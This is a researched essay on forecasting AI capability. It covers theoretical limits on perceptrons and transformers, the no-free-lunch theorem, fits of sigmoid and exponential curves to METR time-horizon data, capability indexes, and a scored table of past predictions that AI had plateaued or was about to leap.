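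Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover multi-layer networks. They wrote only briefly about these networks, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem guaranteeing that multi-layer networks would learn. Backpropagation has no such guarantee, since it can settle on poor weights, but it trained these networks well enough to prove the judgement wrong. In the 1988 edition, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained this way would fail to scale up. This prediction was also a judgement rather than a theorem, and the results of AlexNet and its successors have contradicted it.

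### The book's effect on funding

In a profile published in 1981, Minsky said that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. Olazaran found that much of the field had already collapsed before the book came out. Widrow's group had moved on to antennas and telephone lines by about 1965, largely because it could not train multi-layer networks. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff helped fund AI research at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer. He recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book was published.

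Denicoff put the Navy's grants at about $40,000 to $50,000. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. An amendment to the 1970 defence budget then required military research to have direct military relevance, and a colleague blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants.

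The book still did harm, because people took proofs about one-layer networks to apply to neural networks in general. Papert (1988) acknowledged that the book had demonstrated much less than readers thought, and that it had been misleading on this point. His essay *One AI or Many?*, on the site Daily Papert, retells the episode as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI wants its rival dead to keep ARPA's money.

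*Perceptrons* contains no proof against multi-layer networks. By 1970, however, several capable groups were known to have failed to train them, which was a better reason for doubt than any of the book's theorems.

### Transformers that answer at once

A transformer is fast to train because it processes its input in parallel, but it has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of consecutive steps on a ten-word question as on a ten-thousand-word one. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that this restricts a transformer to solving problems in a class called TC⁰ if it answers immediately after reading its input. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, which is enough to record a position in the text.

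TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on, so it is a perceptron with equal weights. Parity is in TC⁰. In the first layer, gate k fires if at least k inputs are on. The output gate adds the odd-numbered gates that fired and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If three inputs are on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of inputs that are on is odd. The circuit can do this because each first-layer gate receives every input, which Minsky and Papert's restriction did not allow.

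Problems with many steps that each depend on the one before are probably outside TC⁰. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a long list of rearrangements of the cups. A person can find the ball by following the list, but a transformer that answers at once has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers. Other examples include determining whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets and solving systems of linear equations exactly.

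The XOR proof is unconditional, but these results depend on conjectures. Most experts believe that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of n. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and most of them only to exact answers. A large transformer could track the ball through a short list or be right most of the time on a longer one. Greater precision would not help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to levels of precision far beyond practical use.

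Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be an inherent weakness of scaling. Minsky and Papert made a similar judgement about extra layers, but were less careful to label it as speculation. Merrill and Sabharwal also pointed out that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

### What reasoning steps add

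A model that writes out a chain of thought reads its own earlier output. In the cup problem, it can write down the ball's position after each rearrangement, so the next step requires only the latest position and one more rearrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this adds for different numbers of steps:

| Steps before answering, for n tokens of input | What a transformer can compute | Example |
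|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Parity |
| About log n | At most L, the problems a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory | No problem known to benefit |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do | The five cups |
| About n² | At least everything a simple computer can do in n² steps | Routes through one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P | Linear equations |

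A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. The cups are an example because the ball is always in one of five places.

In general, a transformer that takes t steps can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in t steps. It can't do anything that takes a Turing machine much more than t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the same bounds, apart from the exact form of a logarithmic factor.

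The limit is therefore now the amount of computation required. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would mean writing 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps was likely to be impractical. They also proved only that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, with simplified attention and slightly altered normalisation, and not that training will find them. In 1961, researchers likewise knew that suitable weights existed for multi-layer networks, but not whether training would find them.

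A developer can also add steps without making the model write them out. Looped transformers do this by passing their internal results through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that these models can also carry out polynomial-time computations, and that they can match the deterministic computations of chain of thought with the same number of rounds. A third option is to add layers as the problem grows, but *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result that chain of thought can solve inherently serial problems without the extra layers.

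Small differences in how a transformer is defined also affect the results. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the way a theorist models layer normalisation can drastically change what the architecture can compute. Before applying one of these theorems to a real product, a forecaster therefore has to check these details and whether the model reasons before answering.

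### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem covers every learning method, and people often cite it to argue that no general-purpose learner can exist. Its simplest form concerns problems where each input is labelled yes or no. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an average accuracy of exactly 50% on inputs it hasn't seen. With k possible labels, the average accuracy is 1/k.

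Suppose there are eight possible inputs and an algorithm has seen the labels of six. The other two have four possible pairs of labels, all equally likely. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. Its average accuracy on these two inputs is therefore 50%, the same as if it had guessed without seeing the six labels.

This follows from the assumption that all labellings are equally likely, which makes almost every problem pure noise. Fewer than one in a thousand lists of yes-or-no labels can be produced by a computer program more than 10 bits shorter than the list. Real problems are much more regular. For instance, two photographs that differ in a single pixel nearly always show the same object. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues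 that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the uniform assumption with a preference for simple patterns, meaning those that a short program can produce.

The theorem gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one method to another, because support vector machines, neural networks and coin flips all average 50% accuracy under its assumption. A person would too, so the theorem doesn't imply that AI will stall below human ability.

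### Impossibility claims from 2025 and 2026

Some recent claims about language models have a similar weakness. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that every language model must hallucinate, or give false answers, on some inputs. The proof puts all possible models in one numbered list and all possible inputs in another. It defines the correct answer to each input as something other than the output of the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't help, because it is on the list too.

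The proof requires a standard of truth that no model on the list can match, and the paper acknowledges this premise. The proof constructs that standard specifically to make every model fail, so it doesn't show that models must make mistakes about medicine or arithmetic. A simple program can add whole numbers correctly every time, given enough memory. The theorem also sets no minimum error rate, so a model that was wrong once in a trillion questions would be consistent with it.

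*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) claims less than its title suggests, because its results are conditional and describe trade-offs between desirable properties. The paper compares them to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, but only as a historical analogy. To apply the results to a real model, a forecaster would have to show that the model meets the conditions and that users need all the properties at once.

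*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), a draft by an independent researcher, claims much more broadly that for every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules, there is at least one theorem it cannot produce on its own. Buono applies this to AI, legal systems, economic models and the formal system used in his own proof. Even if he is right, a limit this general can't explain why AI would stop improving at any particular level, and AI could still improve enormously with one theorem out of reach.

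*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay defending an earlier book's thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible, makes the broadest claim. It argues that building such a machine would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Critics reply that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The essay responds that this argument establishes nothing. It also argues that recent audits of research methods undermine the evidence from benchmarks.

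The critics' argument depends on an unproved premise about physics, but rejecting an argument that something is possible does not show that it is impossible. The essay's argument also depends on an unproved assumption, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling those systems. Chess programs beat the best players without modelling the human brain. Flawed benchmarks would be a good reason to doubt how capable today's systems are, but weak evidence about what later methods could do.

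### How a proof can help a forecaster

A proof is most useful when it is narrow enough to identify the part of a method that has to change. In 2022 a forecaster could have used the results on transformers to predict that larger models with the same number of layers would still fail on long sequential problems if they had to answer without intermediate steps. The results also suggested that extra consecutive steps would help. They could not show whether those steps would be written text or loops, or that simple reinforcement learning would teach models to use them well.

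The later results also help forecast cost. If a task needs steps proportional to the square of the input's length, doubling the length quadruples the steps. A forecaster can compare that with the price of running a model to estimate when longer problems will become affordable.

Some limits apply to every program. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Any future AI that runs on a computer will have this limit. All existing software has it too, but engineers can still prove that many particular programs stop.

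Proofs are much less useful for predicting when a limit will be overcome. Researchers knew by 1961 that hidden layers would overcome the perceptron's limits, but an effective way to train them did not become popular until 1986. The wait was shorter for transformers. People were already prompting them to write out their reasoning when Merrill and Sabharwal published their first proof in 2022, and o1 followed two years later. In both cases, the wait depended on how soon someone found a good training method, which the theorems did not address.

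## Fitting growth curves to capability trends

To predict dates, many forecasters instead choose a formula for the trend in capability and extend the curve. An exponential implies that rapid growth will continue, while a sigmoid implies a plateau. Both can fit the same past data almost equally well, so the choice of formula often determines the forecast.

### Why early data cannot show a ceiling

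The logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, is the solution to

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the quantity that grows, y' is its rate of growth, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The factor (1 − y/L) is the damping term. When y is 1% of L, this term is 0.99, so the equation is almost y' = ky, whose solution is an exponential. Multiplying out the full equation gives y' = ky − ky²/L, which is largest when y = L/2, so the inflection point of a logistic curve is always at half its ceiling.

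Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would double in each period if there were no damping:

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 39.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but after three periods the curves differ by only 6%. Time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, so a forecaster with measurements as noisy as METR's could not distinguish the curves until much later.

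*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data reveal a sigmoid's growth rate but almost nothing about its ceiling, and that the reverse is true after the inflection point. Three perfect measurements would determine all three parameters of a logistic curve, but only if the process really is logistic. The paper also describes a sigmoid that grows purely exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling. Even unlimited perfect data from below that level would not reveal the ceiling. Something similar could happen in AI if limited supplies of electricity or training text did not slow progress until laboratories had used them up.

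Sigmoid forecasts also tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases arrived. The estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the epidemic reached the real one. A curve with an inflection point long before the end of the data would fit the later points badly, and an inflection point far in the future hardly affects the fit. If the last few points happen to be slightly low, the best fit may therefore put the inflection point near the end of the data.

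Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. Analysts have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, but production has continued to rise. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. These forecasters were right to expect a ceiling, since oil is finite and epidemics end, but they could not determine from their data where it was.

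### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

The best-documented case in AI involves METR's time horizons. In 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* Their curve had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, and only three of the 15 models came out after that day.

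Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the average squared error in the horizons, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2 hours 17 minutes, by 20%. The errors are 0.8 minutes and 27 minutes, so once squared, the GPT-5 error counts more than 1,000 times as much. With logarithms, the two errors count equally. Their fit therefore depended almost entirely on the newest models.

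The uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its length, so the longest horizons are the least certain in minutes. Minimizing squared error in raw time therefore gives the most influence to the measurements with the largest errors. A forecaster might still reasonably give recent models more weight, since GPT-2's performance is little help in predicting 2026.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two parts, one for the abilities of the base language model and one for reasoning:

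h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the base capability and r is the quality of reasoning, which is zero for models not trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much b and r contribute. When b and r both follow sigmoids over time, the fitted inflection points are November 21, 2024 for base capability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. According to this fit, growth in base capability began to slow soon after OpenAI released o1, and improvements in reasoning sustained the overall trend.

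They compared the formulas by their average squared error on the same models they had used to fit them:

| Formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

The simple sigmoid has an advantage here because it is the only formula that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error. The last row shows how much the fitting procedure matters. The two-part model with exponentials can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly when γ₂ is close to zero, yet its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted it to the models' results on individual tasks, and the curve that best fits those results is further from the horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that their two-part models have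 more parameters than METR's curve.

The paper also contains a theorem about technologies whose effects multiply. It considers a product of n sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

where x is time, σ is the standard logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1, and α is at least 2. Before time zero, f grows about as fast as e^(nx). After the last inflection point it stays between 1/4 and 1. In between, each sigmoid contributes a growth rate of about 1 until its own inflection point and very little afterwards, so the overall rate falls from n towards zero.

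The theorem produces a plateau because it assumes that every component has a ceiling and that no new components arrive. It doesn't give a date for the plateau, so Ge and colleagues get theirs from the fitted curves, which have the problems Sandberg's group described. Growth in the theorem's simplified product can only slow, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since about 2024. The fitted model can accelerate because its reasoning term, 1 + γ₂ · r, takes effect only when reasoning models appear.

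Ge and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They said their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their later position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they repeat the disclaimer in its abstract.

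Ge and colleagues' most useful claim is that if AI progress is a series of sigmoids, continued exponential growth requires researchers to keep finding breakthroughs as large as reasoning. They say the data cannot show whether this will happen. A forecaster who accepts the model therefore still has to predict whether methods nobody has found yet will succeed.

### The implied ceiling and later measurements

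A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the simple fit implies a maximum time horizon. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* lists METR's original measurements for the models released on either side of the inflection date, June 6. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes, and GPT-5, from August, had 2 hours 17 minutes. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 50 minutes at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be about twice that, or 3 hours 40 minutes. Even doubling GPT-5's horizon gives only 4 hours 34 minutes.

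Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was already above this level at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Ge and colleagues did not include it in their 15 models. METR measured this with its original tasks, so a change of tasks can't explain the difference. But the confidence interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone was weak evidence against the ceiling.

The next results were much stronger. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is well above 3 hours 40 minutes. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the later Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this result is better evidence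 that the model passed the ceiling than of how far it went.

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, after the data that Ge and colleagues used but before these later results. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has more tasks, including more long ones. METR (2026) found that the revised estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's horizon rose to roughly three hours. If the implied ceiling rose in the same proportion, it would be about 4.8 hours, still below the lower bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval.

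METR has also examined two sources of error that the interval leaves out. Reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in the human times might lower the longest horizons by about 30%, though that estimate is very uncertain. Applying both reductions would put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 5.5 hours. The simple sigmoid's ceiling was almost certainly too low.

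METR's original exponential also underestimated Opus 4.6, though the sigmoid did worse because it ruled out any later value above its ceiling. With a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to only about four hours by February 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours by February.

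These measurements were a weaker test of the two-part model, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then begin to level off. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

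This is evidence against an abrupt plateau in the summer of 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can score. It is weaker evidence against a gradual slowdown, because five months is a short time in such a noisy series. The results show that models lag on judgement, but a single set of scores can't show whether they are catching up.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls the paper's sigmoid the worst of three that forecasters announced too early. The other two concern birth rates, which the United Nations kept expecting to stop falling, and solar power, whose growth official forecasters kept expecting to level off. These examples fit the pattern Sandberg's group found, but the essay includes them because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong. In the essay's example of growth that did stop, the airspeed record rose through several generations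 of engines, each with its own limit, and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation reached its limit.

The essay recommends studying the process behind a trend, since an engineer could work out the limit of an engine without fitting a curve to speed records. For processes that nobody understands, it suggests assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

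### The case for an exponential

METR's original exponential fitted its data closely (R² = 0.98), but data from the early part of a logistic curve would fit an exponential just as well.

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four curves for the growth of AI models' ability over time. It treated METR's tasks like exam questions and used item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Ability in this analysis corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic and power-law curves can rise faster than that, and the fourth curve levels off.

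All four shapes fitted about equally well and had nearly identical calibration. Their forecasts for when a model will reach a given time horizon were very different:

| Shape of ability over time | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
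| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own curve shape is correct. In the first row, the 125-year date is uncertain by about two years, but another shape that fits equally well never reaches 125 years. According to the post, its intervals are also too narrow because they treat the human completion times as exact.

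The good fit of the saturating curve does not support Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid, whose ceiling was about four hours. The saturating curve bends on a logarithmic scale and can have a much higher ceiling. Later measurements can rule out a particular ceiling, but they will usually be consistent with a higher one. The power-law curve could have bent upwards or downwards, and the data favoured an upward bend, which is some evidence that growth was not yet slowing.

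In the comments, a METR staff member pointed out that the original post had used only recent data, and suggested that a straight line or a slightly faster power law would fit best from 2019 onwards. The author refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference between them. The data from earlier models added a visible kink that no smooth curve fitted well.

The post also claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. METR's staff replied that the author had misunderstood their method, and the author conceded part of the point. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent systems. Some tasks have only an estimated human time, and he suspected that the post's analysis treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. By the post's calculation, even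 a tenfold correction would move its forecasts by at most about a year, because it lowers the whole line without changing the slope.

The slope depends on the starting date. In METR's January 2026 estimates, horizons doubled about every 196 days over the full record since 2019, and every 89 days from 2024. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 48 and the faster one by about 5,000. Using the same update, the post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A laboratory can increase a small part of its budget tenfold in a year, but not a part that already makes up most of the total. Unlike a fitted sigmoid, this forecast gives a reason for slower growth that outsiders could check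 against laboratories' spending.

Some of the acceleration may come from the unit of measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard method did.

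The best models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, so it could help explain why horizon growth seemed to accelerate around then, but it can't explain the growth that followed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, fourteen months later, at 12 hours, which is a doubling every 3.4 months. Even at the low end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time is 4.7 months, still faster than the old seven-month trend.

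Errors in the human completion times probably affect the time horizons more than their growth rate. METR usually takes the average time of the people who completed a task and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, however, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

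Together, these analyses make a good case that horizons on METR's tasks grew faster than the seven-month trend in 2024 and 2025. They give much less reason to expect any particular growth rate to hold for another five years.

### Capability indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks into one score. Like the LessWrong analysis, it uses item-response theory, so harder benchmarks can replace old ones as they become saturated. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the score is harder to interpret because its points don't correspond to anything outside the tests, such as hours of human work.

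The index has recently risen in a nearly straight line, though not over its whole history. Epoch AI found in data to December 2025 that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The Russian technology site ixbt.com gives Epoch's more recent estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures come from different versions and periods, so their difference is not good evidence of acceleration.

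Linear growth on the index can mean exponential growth in time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. People who call recent progress linear and people who call it exponential may therefore be describing the same growth using different measures.

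Anthropic's version of the index shows a sharper change. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and published a report on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models. METR thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

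An apparent acceleration can depend on the newest data points as much as an apparent plateau does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. A jump and a steeper slope look alike at first, as an exponential and a sigmoid do, but they imply very different capability levels a few years later.

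METR gave other reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. METR estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

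Naam adds that Anthropic had trailed the best systems and that much of its acceleration was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the field, so its growth rate is a poor guide to the frontier's. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

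METR's investigators also looked for limits that they could not infer from a curve. They saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, though they had changed their minds several times and were not confident. They were looking directly for the damping term in the logistic equation, which is better than inferring it from a curve that has not yet started to flatten, even if the answer is uncertain.

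### Growth on real research tasks

Benchmarks and indexes rely mostly on self-contained tasks with clear answers, but OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at the work its own researchers give them. In *Research acceleration*, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

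Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the capability index into a time horizon gives one 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

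His conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose. METR's formula for the chance of success can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's four percentages, by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, so the fitted curve flattened and success on short tasks barely rose. With only two groups of tasks in each month, the formula fits any data perfectly, and the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. But the calculation shows how two forecasters could see either rapid growth or something close to a plateau in the same results.

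## Past predictions that AI had reached a ceiling or was about to leap

Most predictions of a plateau or a leap are remarks by well-known researchers or executives, not extrapolations from a fitted curve. Someone says that AI has hit a wall, or that machines will do some job within five years, and people repeat the remark long afterwards. Optimists cite the plateaus that didn't happen and sceptics the leaps that didn't, but these examples do little to help judge a new prediction unless one also asks why the old ones were wrong.

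The table scores fourteen well-known predictions on their wording and any deadline they included. A prediction counts as too vague if its author could plausibly have claimed to be right whatever happened.

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 | Failed |
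| Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | No chess program can play even amateur chess | A program beat Dreyfus in 1967 | Too vague: a description, with no forecast |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, researchers will have substantially solved AI | They had not done so by the late 1990s | Failed |
| James Lighthill, 1973 | General-purpose programs cannot cope with large problems | True of the programs he reviewed, but not of some later ones | Too vague: no measure or date |
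| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | The program that won in 1997 could only play chess | Failed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Radiologists still read the scans in 2021 | Failed |
| François Chollet, 2017 | Deep learning has reached diminishing returns in vision and speech | Error rates kept falling, at rising cost | Too vague: no rate or threshold |
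| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | It had none | Failed |
| Jerome Pesenti, December 2019 | No AI experiment will cost nine or ten figures | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million | Failed |
| Neil Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | On current trends, 5% error on ImageNet would cost about $100 billion | Nobody pursued that target in that way | Untested |
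| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves with the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 | Failed |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be near a point of diminishing returns | GPT-4 came out a year later | Too vague: no measure or date |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Larger pretraining runs are bringing smaller gains | Developers turned to reasoning models, and capabilities kept rising | Held for pretraining at the time |
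| Critics of GPT-5, August 2025 | AI may not get much better than this | METR's longest time horizon rose from about 3 hours to 12 in six months | Too vague: no measure or date |

### Chess as a test of intelligence

Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction was specific enough to be proved wrong, since IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until thirty years after the deadline. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, but whether that came true depends on which critics are chosen. Muehlhauser (2016) traced the chess prediction and many other early forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, so that he could read them in context.

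Early AI researchers cared about chess because they thought it would lead to everything else. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Hofstadter held much the same belief, but it led him to predict a ceiling rather than a leap. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess could beat everyone, because playing that well would take general intelligence. Deep Blue, which only played chess, won by examining about 200 million positions a second, which showed that both forecasts were based on a mistake about what chess requires.

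Dreyfus, a philosopher, made his remark about amateur chess in a RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He was describing the programs of 1965, but when MIT's Mac Hack beat him two years later, many people in AI took the game as a refutation. His main argument was that the symbolic methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus was partly to blame, since he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with symbolic rules.

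Lighthill, a mathematician, reviewed AI for the British government in 1973. He blamed the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies as a problem grows, until no computer can search them all. This was a fair diagnosis of programs that relied on search, but it did not establish that researchers would fail to find methods that needed less search, and he set no test that later programs could pass. The government used his report to end support for AI research at all but two universities, according to a history that Muehlhauser cites.

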